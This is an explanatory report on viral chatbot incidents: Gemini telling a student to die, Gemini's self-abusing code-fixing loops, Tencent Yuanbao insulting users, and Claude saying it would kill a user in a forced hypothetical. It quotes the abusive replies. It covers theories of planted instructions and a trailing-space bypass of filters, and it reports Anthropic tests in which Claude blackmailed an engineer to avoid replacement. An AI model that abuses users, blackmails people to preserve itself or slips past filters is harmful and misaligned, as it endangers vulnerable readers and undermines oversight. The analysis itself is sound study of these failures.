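Nine months after the Copilot screenshots, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan named Vidhay Reddy was using Google's assistant Gemini for coursework when it told him to die. He hadn't asked it to play a character or continue a story. His sister posted a link to the full conversation, hosted on Google's site, so anyone could read his messages as well as the reply.

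### Twenty messages about ageing

The log, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), is dated 13 November. It contains 20 messages from Reddy and is about 36,000 characters long, much of it text he had pasted in. That is about 9,000 tokens, using the common rule of thumb of four characters per token for English.

Reddy began with essay questions. He first asked why older adults struggle to make their income last after retirement and what social workers can do about it. He had Gemini turn its answer from a list into paragraphs, then add the terms "micro", "mezzo" and "macro", which social workers use for individuals, groups and society as a whole. His next five messages were about why older people are vulnerable to financial exploitation. One of them was just "add more".

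With the ninth message he moved on to what looks like a quiz. In four multiple-choice questions he had to match types of elder abuse to descriptions such as hitting, neglecting someone's nutrition or threatening to abandon them. Others were true/false statements. He seems to have worked through the quiz in order. The pasted question numbers fall between 5 and 16, his open questions about preventing abuse, memory and attention come where 6, 8 and 14 would be, and only question 12 is missing.

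Gemini's first 19 answers were polite, though not always right. When asked for an example of psychological abuse, it chose the option about using an older person's money, which it later gave as the example of financial abuse. Reddy's messages contain no insults or role-play. They are often curt, but four include "please", and one of those came just before the hostile reply.

The last message was raw quiz text with no instruction. It opened with a true/false statement about children who live with their grandparents, followed by "Question 15 options:" and the choices run together as "TrueFalse". The heading of question 16, worth one point, came next, then the word "Listen" on its own line. After several blank lines, the message ended with a statement that people's social networks expand as they age and another "TrueFalse".

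A commenter on Slashdot's *Google AI Gemini Threatens College Student* (2024) explains that the shared page showed only the start of this message until a reader expanded it. This may be why some coverage mentions only the first statement. For example, Information Age's *Please die Google's AI abuses grad student* says the abuse came after Reddy "raised the subject of parentless households".

### The reply and Google's two statements

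Instead of choosing true or false, Gemini began its reply with "This is for you, human. You and only you." It told Reddy that he was not special, important or needed. The reply then had five sentences beginning "You are a", which called him "a waste of time and resources" and "a burden on society" and went on to say he was bad for the earth and the universe. It ended by asking him to die.

The repeated sentence opening can explain why the reply continued as it did, but not how it started. The same is true of one of Copilot's threats to Roach.

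Reddy's sister Sumedha was sitting beside him. In *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, Morales traces the story to a Reddit post in r/artificial by u/dhersie, who shared screenshots and the link and also sent Google a report. Information Age gives the post's title as "Gemini told my brother to DIE".

Google told CBS News that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that the reply was an example, according to the outlet's *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Google added that the reply had violated its policies and that it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring". TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* notes that several other outlets received the same text.

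In the second statement, given to Information Age, Google called the reply "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". It said it was working to disable further sharing or continuation of the conversation while it investigated. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes a nearly identical statement from X, which refers to "these responses" in the plural. People who opened the link had been able to continue the chat, and some had posted more hostile replies, so Google may have meant those as well.

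Google did not identify a cause in either statement, and the two suggest different kinds. If the reply was an example of what language models sometimes do, it could have appeared in almost any conversation, whereas if it was specific to this one, something in the context probably made it more likely.

The reply was "non-sensical" only in that it didn't answer the question. One Slashdot commenter called it "a very specific way to be 'non-sensical'". The text is grammatical and coherent, and it addresses the reader directly.

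The siblings told CBS that the message was more serious than Google's word for it implied, and warned that it could push someone who was alone and "in a bad mental place" over the edge. The first version of the CBS News article attributes this warning to Sumedha, who was relieved that her brother had had her support. Her brother made a similar point in CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI* and said he had trouble sleeping in the following days. He compared the reply to a fire started by an electrical device, for which the manufacturer would be responsible.

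Their argument doesn't depend on what caused the reply. Nothing in the reply refers to Reddy's life or his messages, so it could have been addressed to anyone, including someone who already felt like a burden. His questions also gave no sign of his state of mind. Screening users' messages for distress would have found nothing to act on, and only a check on the reply itself could have protected a vulnerable reader.

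Google says that Gemini has filters against encouraging harmful acts. They missed a plain request to die, which is hard to explain. The filters may have taken the conversation into account and been more permissive because the subject was abuse, which a social work student has to be able to read about. Google did not say whether the filters failed to recognise the text or never checked it.

Some Slashdot commenters thought the siblings were overreacting. One pointed out that the reply was not strictly a death threat, since Gemini had not said it would do anything to Reddy. That fairly corrects some of the headlines, but it doesn't address the siblings' worry about what a reader might do.

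### Voice messages and planted instructions

Many people who read the log suspected a trick. Some thought the word "Listen" and the blank lines below it looked like the remains of a voice message. One Slashdot commenter proposed that Reddy entered question 15 and was called away before sending it. In this theory, a friend then typed "Listen", dictated the abuse for Gemini to repeat, and added blank lines to push the word off the screen. Reddy would then have come back, pasted in question 16 and sent everything.

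The log supports a simpler explanation, that "Listen" was a button label Reddy copied from the quiz page along with the question. The word comes directly after "Question 16 (1 point)", where the page might have had a button for hearing the question read aloud. In his earlier messages, Reddy had pasted one question at a time, starting from the question's own text and leaving out the heading above it. His last message was the only one to cover two questions, so it was the only one to include the heading between them. The blank lines are not suspicious either, because several of his multiple-choice questions have them between the options.

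The voice theory also requires that speech reached the model without any of the words appearing in the log. The log alone can't rule this out, but everything in it can be explained without a recording.

A second theory is that someone planted the instruction elsewhere. Al-Sibai's *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User, Calling Them "Stain on the Universe"* reports speculation that the user had created a "Gem", a custom version of Gemini with its own instructions, designed to misbehave. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions the possibility of a malicious prompt uploaded through Google Docs. A Slashdot commenter believed users could share just part of a chat. If so, an earlier message could have told Gemini what to write when it saw the words "question 15".

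An instruction like that would be consistent with 19 normal answers, because it would do nothing until the trigger appeared. But no message in the log refers to a document or a Gem. The chat's title also matches the first visible question, as it would if the chat really began there and Gemini named it after that question. This is only weak evidence against such an instruction, since a shared page may not display everything the model received.

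Google's records could settle the matter, since they should show any audio, uploaded file, custom instruction or missing turn. Another Slashdot commenter quoted a Google privacy notice saying that the company keeps conversations for up to 72 hours even for users who have switched off their activity history. The commenter asked why Google hadn't said so if Reddy had told Gemini to write the message.

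Al-Sibai notes that Google did not blame the user when asked about the story. This makes it less likely that the user tricked Gemini, because Google would have had the same incentive to blame him as Microsoft, which had blamed its users' prompts in February. Reddy also told CBS News that he had done nothing to incite the reply. However, Google didn't answer CBS's specific questions about whether someone could manipulate Gemini into writing such a thing, and it may have preferred not to accuse a student in public, so a trick can't be ruled out.

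### What the conversation could have contributed

If nobody planted the reply, Gemini generated it from Reddy's messages, its own earlier answers and Google's hidden instructions. Some readers suspected that part of this context was missing. When a chat outgrows the context window, the software has to drop part of it, usually the oldest turns. Dropping them could remove much of the evidence that the replies come from a helpful assistant.

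The conversation, at about 9,000 tokens, was short compared with the context windows Google advertised for Gemini in 2024, though the service may have given the model less text than the maximum. The log offers little evidence of whether Gemini lost earlier messages, because Reddy usually pasted in the passage he wanted it to work on. Only the message "add more" clearly depended on an earlier turn, and Gemini understood it. From the ninth message onward, Gemini could have answered each question without remembering the others.

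Lost context would not by itself explain the abusive reply, because a model that saw only the last message would have seen two easy quiz questions. The theory is more plausible if the software dropped the polite essay work and kept the questions about abuse, but only Google could check which text the model received. Long conversations can also weaken the assistant persona without any loss of text.

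Another explanation is that the reply echoed the subject of the course. Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher in computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that Gemini had produced content "based on the theme of the conversation, which was negative". Three of the quiz questions include harassment and verbal intimidation among their options, and a passage that Reddy pasted into his twelfth message describes emotional abuse as insulting, humiliating or threatening someone. The reply could almost serve as an example of such abuse, since an abusive carer might well tell a dependent older person that they are a burden and that nobody needs them. One reader who commented on Morales's article thought Gemini had given such an example but left out the introduction and quotation marks.

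But Gemini had answered every question about abuse in a neutral tone. The last of those questions came two messages before the hostile reply, and in between Gemini defined three kinds of attention in the same tone. This explanation also doesn't fit well with the word "human", which a cruel carer would be unlikely to use when addressing an elderly person.

"Human" is a more natural form of address for a machine. HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student 'You're A Burden, Please Die'* calls the reply "Agent Smith-like", after the program in *The Matrix* that despises humanity. Science fiction probably also supplied much of what Copilot wrote as SupremacyAGI, but Copilot's users had introduced an ominous machine and Reddy had not.

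Reddy's twelfth message does contain a faint cue. One passage in the pasted notes is by a writer who claims to understand a theory of ageing even though "I cannot personally feel emotions", and who then imagines how the theory might appear in human behaviour. This reads like chatbot output pasted into his notes. If so, the context included an AI contrasting itself with people, as well as descriptions of verbal abuse. But the passage is friendly, and Gemini gave eight more ordinary answers before the outburst. At most, the passage may have made Gemini slightly more likely to write as an AI addressing a human.

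A popular reading was that Gemini had lost patience with doing someone's homework. In the opening post of *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user claimed that the student was cheating on an online test and that Gemini "acted appropriately". Another user replied that AI predicts text and doesn't feel anger. The homework could still have prompted the reply, because a model can imitate irritation without feeling any. People who paste homework into online forums are sometimes insulted, so an insult is one possible continuation of raw quiz text.

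The log gives this idea limited support. The last message was especially untidy and contained no request, but Gemini had already answered six numbered quiz questions that Reddy had pasted without an instruction. An irritated forum user would probably also have mentioned homework, laziness or cheating, and the reply mentions none of them. The points in the heading suggest that the quiz may have counted toward a grade. That could matter to Reddy's university, but the abuse was still unprovoked.

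Descriptions of abuse, a pasted passage in an AI's voice and an untidy final message might each have slightly raised the probability of a hostile reply, and their effects could have combined. Google could have tested this by removing one of them at a time and regenerating the last reply.

Some Reddit users asked Gemini and ChatGPT what had gone wrong. Gemini suggested a "temporary glitch or error", according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*. This explanation was also generated text, like Bing's explanations to Roose, and gave the users no information about how Gemini had produced the original reply.

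### Attempts to reproduce the reply

The reply may have had no special trigger. Because an assistant picks its words partly at random, even a very unlikely reply will eventually appear if enough people use the assistant. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* called it "tricky" to make Gemini follow the rules, since language models are probabilistic and keep producing new responses. Gemini gave nineteen harmless answers before the extreme one, which is consistent with this explanation.

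A rare sample can start with an ordinary word. Gemini had begun its answers to the quiz with words such as "True", "False" or "The answer is", and "This" would have been just as ordinary, as in "This statement is true". But once it had written "This is for you", few continuations still led to a quiz answer. Two or three unlikely choices near the beginning could have been enough to produce the hostile reply. Google could have calculated how unlikely they were by running the same version of the model on the same context.

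A rare reply like this could be equally unlikely in every conversation, or fairly likely in a few. Suppose that Gemini produces such a reply once in every 100 million answers (an invented figure). It might have that chance in every conversation, or it might have a one in ten chance in a particular kind of context that occurs once in every 10 million answers. In the second case, Google could look for what those contexts have in common and try to fix the problem. Repeating Reddy's conversation would help to distinguish the two cases.

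PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that the reply recurred. It wrote that multiple users had "independently verified" the incident and that a "technical investigation" had found a possible trigger. But the article's only evidence is a few people's posts on X, which describe two different tests.

In the first, a user called Snazzah continued the shared chat by replying "But I don't want to". Another user, Kol Tregaskes, posted screenshots of what followed. Gemini acknowledged the objection but again encouraged the user to die. At the time, Gemini offered several drafts of each answer. PPC Land says in one place that all three drafts were harmful before Gemini fell back on a message with crisis resources, but writes in its summary that the third draft contained those resources.

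If the screenshots are genuine, Google's filters failed badly by letting through more encouragement to die after the user had refused. The screenshots are little help in explaining the first reply, because that reply was already in the context when Gemini wrote the later ones, just as Bing's earlier stubborn answers were in the Avatar quarrel.

The second test involves trailing spaces, meaning blanks after the last visible character of a message. A user called sasuke_420 wrote that the problem occurred "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space". An added space may change how the software divides the text into tokens, and a different sequence of tokens gives somewhat different probabilities for what comes next.

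PPC Land treats this post as a finding that trailing spaces appeared to make harmful replies more likely. But the post doesn't say how many times sasuke_420 tried, how often the reply came back without the space, or which message ended with the space. "Pretty often" could mean two attempts out of five. If the original abuse was still in the chat during these attempts, which is unclear, this test has the same weakness as Snazzah's.

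The same user added that waiting a while or changing accounts "seems to fix things right up". PPC Land took this to mean that the hostile replies stopped, but if the user was trying to reproduce them, it could mean that they came back. Either way, something other than the text seems to have affected the results, perhaps because Google was running different versions of Gemini or changing its filters that day.

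If Google had blocked the exact text of Reddy's conversation, adding a space could have bypassed the block. The space would then have let through a reply that was already likely, without making it more likely. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Google's claim that it had taken action. A proper comparison of messages with and without the space would have had to account for this possibility.

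Müller (2024), in *Disturbing AI incident*, writes that the first hostile reply was one of three drafts Gemini offered, and that the other two were harmless. If so, the same context could also lead to an ordinary answer. But the log contains only one reply to the last message, and Müller's article appeared a day after the screenshots of Snazzah's drafts, so it may have confused those drafts with the original reply. Even if the claim is correct, one hostile draft out of three is poor evidence of a high rate of hostile replies, since nobody would have posted three harmless ones.

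A better test would have kept the first 19 exchanges and Reddy's last message unchanged and generated the final answer many times. If 1,000 attempts had produced no hostile replies, the true rate would very probably have been below 0.3%, because a rate that high would produce at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If dozens had appeared, the next step would have been to look for a cause in the conversation, starting by replacing the questions about abuse with neutral ones.

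Outsiders had only a short time to try anything similar. The shared chat was still available when HotHardware wrote about it, but Google was moving to stop people from continuing it. By 17 November, a Slashdot commenter had found that Gemini refused to answer when asked in the same chat why it had written the message. Once Google had changed the filters or the model, a failed attempt could not show how likely the reply had been on the day Reddy received it.

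### Why this case carries more weight

Reddy's conversation is stronger evidence than most of the earlier ones, partly because the log was on Google's site, where a forger couldn't easily add a page. Readers could also check a suspicious detail such as "Listen" against the rest of the conversation.

Reddy wanted answers to a quiz, one of the most common student requests, and he told CBS News that he had used Gemini several times before without trouble. In the earlier Copilot cases, users had often done more to prompt the replies. Fraser, who also published his whole exchange, had implied in it that Copilot considered itself the Joker. The people who brought out the SupremacyAGI persona had pasted in a scene about a machine that demands worship. The emoji request was harmless in itself, but it often came from people who hoped to make Copilot misbehave.

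Google could compare the public page with its own records, and it accepted that Gemini had written the reply and that the reply broke its rules, even though it had an obvious interest in finding another explanation. It did not claim, as Microsoft had about Copilot in February, that people who used the product as intended would not see such replies.

Poor training is also a weaker explanation for this reply than for Bing's outbursts. Willison had suggested that Microsoft rushed Bing out with too little post-training, and its frequent outbursts in the first week were consistent with that. Gemini was a more mature product by November 2024. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he found the reply particularly worrying because Google had "put a lot of effort" into preventing harmful output.

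## Outbursts during coding help: Gemini in 2025 and Tencent's Yuanbao in 2026

In June 2025, seven months after Reddy's conversation, people began posting replies in which Gemini insulted itself while trying to fix their code. These replies were not hostile to the user, but they came from ordinary requests, and in the longest log the language got worse over dozens of steps. In January 2026, Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, became hostile toward a user during similar work.

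### Gemini's debugging logs

The engineer Duncan Haldane posted a screenshot on X on 23 June, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing*. *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) transcribes the screenshot, in which Gemini wrote "I quit", called the code and the test cursed and itself a fool, and advised Haldane to find a more competent assistant. Gemini also said it would delete all the files it had created, though that statement alone doesn't show that it deleted any.

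The longest log came in July from a Reddit user, Level-Impossible13, who was building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The user had left Gemini to work on it in Cursor, another company's code editor. There, the model edits the code, the software runs a test and adds the result to the context, and the model tries again, with no need for anyone to type between attempts.

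PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* follows the log from the first attempt, when Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool". After four more, it described the session as a marathon, announced the moment of truth and then wrote "I am defeated". It made more than 20 further attempts, during which it called itself a monument to hubris and a broken man. Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes a passage in which Gemini planned one more very careful fix, after which it would be "free from this torment". In its final report, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and every possible and impossible universe, then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

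There were only a few public reports. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) names one more user, TatoPennato, who had asked Gemini to merge some old files. ITC.ua's *I'm a disgrace to the profession and this planet* quotes the reply, in which Gemini called itself a fraud, a fake, a joke and a clown in a run of short sentences. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Funny Derailing of Gemini Pro for Lint Errors* (2025), describes three outbursts that each followed the request "fix my lint errors please" (lint errors are warnings from a program that checks code for likely mistakes). Each request was made in a new chat, so the outbursts didn't require a long conversation, although a single request in Cursor can set off many steps.

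On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Google was working on a fix. Windows Central reports that a spokesperson later told Ars Technica that the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that Google had already shipped updates to address it. That figure is only an upper limit, so the actual share could be much lower. It may also include loops without any self-abuse. Users of a later model were still describing such loops on Google's developer forum in *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*.

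### How a loop builds

Language models tended to get stuck in loops long before Gemini. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this tendency in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), using a small model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the next copy.

In one of their examples, "I love oranges", many words could follow "I love". After "I love oranges. I love", the model assigns "oranges" a higher probability because that word already followed "I love" earlier in the context. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in the next copy. Further copies raised the average probability almost every time, until it levelled off.

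Consecutive repeated sentences made up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text, so the model can't simply have been reproducing a common human habit. Xu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to copy whatever followed the same words the last time they appeared. This shortcut is often useful, because names and technical terms recur in a document.

Gemini's final report fits this pattern. After writing "I am a disgrace to my profession", Gemini was likely to begin the next sentence with "I am a disgrace to my" too. For a while only the ending changed, and each new sentence added another copy of the opening. Once Gemini dropped the endings, every sentence was identical to the one before it, and all the text just before the next token made another copy more likely.

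The effect must have become very strong to produce 85 more copies after the first. If each copy had a 50% chance of leading to another, the chance of that happening would be about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. At 99%, it would be about 43% (0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 0.43). Random sampling normally helps a model escape repetition, but it rarely selects anything else when one continuation has nearly all the probability.

Larger models have the same weakness. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that ten copies of a sentence sharply raised its probability in models with up to 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted "purple", a word that had not come up before, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.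 Because the researchers chose the word, the insertions must have caused the repetition.

None of these experiments used Gemini, and *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that more than one mechanism can keep a model repeating itself. Copying is still a good explanation for the 86 identical sentences, but a poor one for the 20 or more attempts before them, when Gemini kept expressing despair in new ways.

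### Despair before the loop

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether repeated failure produces this kind of language. They gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles, then rejected every answer with a message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another AI model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 5 or more as high.

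Gemma, a family of models that Google releases for anyone to download, had the highest scores. The average for its 27-billion-parameter version rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of that version's eight-turn conversations reached a high score, compared with fewer than 1% in the families other than Gemma and Gemini, including Claude and GPT. Gemini also scored well above those families, and apologized for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. Mikulik and Saunders work at Anthropic, which competes with Google, and Anthropic's Claude did the scoring, but a model from OpenAI rescored a sample and its scores mostly matched Claude's.

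The study also suggests that post-training is the main reason Gemma's answers show more despair than those of two other model families, Qwen and OLMo. The researchers took the neutral first 20 tokens of answers that later became frustrated, paraphrased them and had several models continue them. All three families had similar tendencies before post-training. Gemma produced high frustration in 2% of continuations before post-training and 6% after it, while Qwen and OLMo produced none after it.

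Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut the share of Gemma's answers that scored high from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extremely frustrated answer, 38% of its continuations still scored high. Even a model trained to answer calmly can apparently continue a breakdown that is already in its context, much as Copilot seems to have continued in the voice of someone who had broken a promise.

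Soligo and colleagues couldn't examine Gemini's training, and Gemini's replies stayed coherent in their tests, unlike those at the end of the Reddit log. Still, the results suggest that Kilpatrick's diagnosis was incomplete. If Gemini resembles Gemma, a fix that only stopped the loops would have left it prone to the despairing replies that preceded them.

In one reply, Gemini Flash, a faster version of Gemini, refused to continue and told the user it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". The complaint was about the user, as in Yuanbao's outbursts, but it was far from abusive.

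### Yuanbao and the sticker feature

Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao each day, many through Tencent's messaging app WeChat. On 2 January 2026, a user called Jianghan complained about Yuanbao on the social platform RedNote. Jianghan had asked it to fix an emoji or sticker feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks, according to Capital FM's *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’*.

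World Journal's *改代碼卻被AI狂罵「傻逼」 網友質疑：這是員工冒充吧* reproduces the Chinese text of two replies. In one, Yuanbao wrote that it had never met such a fussy user, asked whether all the changes weren't getting annoying, and told Jianghan to adjust the page's styling code without its help. In the other, it called the request "sb", a crude abbreviation meaning stupid, and said that anyone who wanted stickers could use a plug-in. It also complained that people waste others' time every day and finished with "get lost". A third screenshot was full of the letter "b", which may have been gibberish or an insult and looks like a repetition loop.

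Jianghan said the insults came twice within two hours, and that the messages contained no banned words or sensitive topics. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that the evidence included a screen recording as well as screenshots. Tencent supported Jianghan's account in its apology, saying that the user "did nothing wrong to trigger this response" (translated by Li in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, 2026).

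Tencent posted the apology as a comment on Saturday. It called the replies "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output", denied that a person had written them and promised an internal investigation. By Monday morning the original post had disappeared.

### Why people suspected a human

Many readers thought a Tencent employee had written the replies, which sounded like someone sick of revisions. One commenter noticed that the replies used spaces instead of punctuation, as people do when they can't be bothered to type properly. Others asked how a rare error could happen twice in two hours.

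Yuanbao already had a reputation for sounding human. According to the financial news service 經濟通, Tencent had promoted its replies in WeChat comment sections as sensitive to users' emotions and human in tone. In December 2025, people suspected that staff were writing Yuanbao's friendly social media comments in shifts, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026). Tencent answered that the model alone wrote every reply labelled as AI-generated.

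None of this is strong evidence of a human author. Models learn from forums and chats where people leave out punctuation, so they can leave it out too. A reply that mentions all the changes doesn't have to come from a tired person either, because the earlier requests are normally still in the model's context.

The objection about timing is stronger, but it counts against Tencent's explanation without suggesting a human author. Suppose that one reply in a million is abusive and that Jianghan received 100 replies in those two hours (both numbers are invented). If every reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of two or more abusive ones would be about 1 in 200 million. More likely, something in these exchanges raised the risk, perhaps the first insult if both came in the same chat, though the error could still be rare overall.

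Tencent said it had checked its logs. According to the Taiwanese report *騰訊AI「元寶」造反了* (魏, 2026), Tencent first denied that people were writing live replies and asked the user for records, then compared the records and confirmed its answer. The early denial isn't suspicious in itself, since a company can know how its own product works before it looks at a log. But the public had only Tencent's word for what the logs contained.

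### The New Year greeting

Yuanbao produced another insult six weeks later, despite the promised improvements. On Chinese New Year's Eve, a lawyer in Xi'an asked it for a greeting image suited to his profession. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) says he gave about five instructions because he disliked the results. In the last image, an obscene insult about his mother replaced a wish for a happy new year and a smooth career.

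He said he had used no prohibited or suggestive language. Liberty Times' *其實是真人* (2026) reports that before the last image he had called the designs ugly and asked what the hell Yuanbao had made. He was criticising the work and hadn't asked for abuse, but his tone makes this case less clearly unprovoked than Jianghan's.

Tencent now said the model had produced abnormal output while processing a conversation of several turns, and that it had corrected the problem. This explanation is more specific than January's and fits both cases, since both users had been asking for repeated changes, but it doesn't include what went wrong over those turns. The lawyer was dissatisfied with the apology, which again came as a comment. He said he couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written it, according to 김 (2026), in *중텐센트 AI, 작업수정 5차례 지시했더니 “개XX” 욕설 내놔*.

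### Did the models learn this from programmers?

Frustrated programmers write insults aimed at themselves, as Gemini did, and at other people, as Yuanbao did. Someone alone with a bug may call themselves an idiot in a code comment. Someone asked for yet another client change, or asked a basic question on a forum, may tell the other person to do it themselves. Gemini was working through failed tests with nobody watching, while Yuanbao was responding to a person who kept asking for revisions.

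PC Gamer suggested that Gemini had picked up its self-criticism from programmers' writing online, and an unnamed analyst quoted by Li guessed that Yuanbao had learned its insults from programmers' notes. Some of the wording supports these explanations, since Gemini's phrases about disgracing its family and having a stroke describe human experiences and must have come from human writing of some kind. According to TechRadar, The Register suggested another possible source, gloomy fictional robots such as Marvin the Paranoid Android.

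Imitation remains a hypothesis in both cases. The Gemma study didn't test it, and says its results can't separate learned patterns from role-play or some internal state. Its comparison suggests that imitation alone is not enough, because other companies' models were presumably also trained on plenty of angry programmers' writing, yet they stayed calm under the same rejections. The situation alone doesn't determine whom a model blames either, since Gemini mostly blamed itself even when a user was rejecting its answers.

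Neither company appears to have published evidence for its diagnosis. Google gave one rough percentage and Tencent described a log check, but neither released logs, error rates or a technical account. Either company could have tested the imitation hypothesis by training two copies of a small model, one on data without angry code comments and forum replies, and giving both the same failing code.

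## Claude's "yes" and Gemini's KFC threat: viral screenshots of 2026

Tencent confirmed that Yuanbao had written the insults its users posted. Two other exchanges that spread widely in 2026 have no such confirmation. In March, Katie Miller, a podcaster married to White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, posted screenshots in which Anthropic's Claude said it would kill her if she stood between it and a physical body. In November, an X user posted screenshots in which Gemini threatened to find him because he kept asking why KFC is called KFC.

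### How Claude got to "yes"

Sengupta's *Elon Musk thinks X user's 'concerning conversation' with Claude AI is 'troubling'* gives the fullest account of Miller's screenshots. The first visible question begins "So I'll ask you again", so Miller had evidently asked something similar before and wanted a different or clearer answer. The news reports don't quote those earlier turns. She asked whether Claude would kill her if it wanted a physical body, she was standing in the way and killing her was possible. Claude could have rejected the premise, but Miller had stipulated everything except whether it would go through with the killing.

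Claude answered "Yeah - logically, I probably would", provided that it was "truly rational and goal-oriented", she was the only obstacle, and it was able to remove her. It added that this was uncomfortable to say.

Miller then asked for a yes or no with "No explanation", which left no room for the conditions, and Claude wrote "Yes". Her caption also left out the premise that Claude wanted a body. She wrote that if she stood in the way of its becoming a physical being, "it would kill me", and asked whether people trusted this AI for their kids. Someone who read only the caption and the last answer would not have known that Claude's longer answer was about an imagined version of itself.

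Leading questions provoked this reply. It is a borderline case of hostility because Claude did not insult Miller or wish her harm.

Elon Musk reposted the screenshots on 27 March with the comment "Troubling", according to NDTV. The coverage includes no reply from Anthropic. Some people on X argued that Claude had only mirrored the user.

Sengupta's newspaper, the Hindustan Times, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity whether they would ever kill a human to get a physical body. All five firmly refused. But the newspaper asked a more open question than Miller had, and it could not have recreated his conversation from the screenshots because they omitted the earlier turns. Claude's refusal is therefore compatible with Miller having led it to a different answer.

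### What a forced answer shows

A forced-choice question limits the respondent to a fixed set of answers. Suppose that Claude, without that limit, would dispute the premise 90% of the time, say no 6% of the time and say yes 4% of the time (these numbers are invented). If an instruction rules out disputing the premise and the other two answers keep their proportions, "yes" rises from 4% to 40%. The model is the same, but the user no longer sees its usual answer. In Miller's conversation, "yes" was probably even more likely, because Claude had just written a qualified yes and "no" would have contradicted it.

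However, "no" was one of the two answers Miller allowed. If the screenshots are genuine, they show that a user could lead Claude into saying it would kill them, and that Claude didn't back down when given an easy chance. Anthropic would have good reason to fix this. A child could take "Yes" literally, so Miller's question about children was fair even though her caption left out the conditions.

The exchange is much weaker evidence about what Claude wants or would do. An agent with a single goal, a single obstacle and the ability to remove it has no reason to hold back, because the description leaves out everything else it might value. Claude's longer answer follows almost automatically from those conditions. The important question is whether Claude resembles such an agent, and the conversation assumed that it does.

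Researchers can study this better by giving a model a chance to act. Thubron's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails suggesting that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Across several versions of Claude, Anthropic found blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened the model's goals or existence. These scenarios were artificial too, but the researchers could repeat them and count how often the model resorted to blackmail, without relying on its prediction of its own behaviour.

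Anthropic says none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in testing. The reports on Miller's screenshots don't identify the version she used. If it was one of those later models, a model could avoid blackmail in tests and still say, in a hypothetical, that it would kill someone.

In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Musk, who has long warned about AI, replied "Maybe me too", which Fortune (2026) reads as an admission that he may have contributed to that text. Miller's question also involves a machine that wants something and a human in its way, so the same kind of text may have made "yes" more likely, though nobody appears to have tested this.

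In another screenshot, a user asked Claude to describe "white pride" in one word and got "Racism", then asked the same about "black pride" and got "Empowerment". The conservative outlet Blaze News reproduced both answers, which is good evidence that Claude gave them. But the one-word limit left no room for reasons, so the answers don't show how Claude would have defended or qualified the contrast.

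### Miller's stake in a competitor

Miller had worked for Musk in the Department of Government Efficiency and left the White House when he did. *Katie Miller—who left Trump's White House with Elon Musk—surfaces at xAI* (Mathews, 2025) reports that by July 2025 she was writing to journalists from an email address at xAI, Musk's AI company. xAI's assistant, Grok, competes with Claude.

Katie Miller's financial interest in xAI became public only after the March post. The Daily Beast's *Katie Miller's Bombshell Million-Dollar Secret Exposed*, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that she began consulting for xAI in August 2025 and acquired a stake worth more than $1 million on 19 December, which she had not disclosed to her followers. From then on, she posted negatively about Anthropic 64 times and positively about xAI and Grok 161 times.

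Miller denied having a conflict of interest. She said, "I'm not getting paid to post," and that she owned stock in a company, as other people do. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, said the Federal Trade Commission's rules would require someone in Miller's position to disclose a financial motive. The commission's chairman publicly defended Miller, according to El Español's *Katie Miller, asesora de Trump, atacó 500 veces a ChatGPT* (2026).

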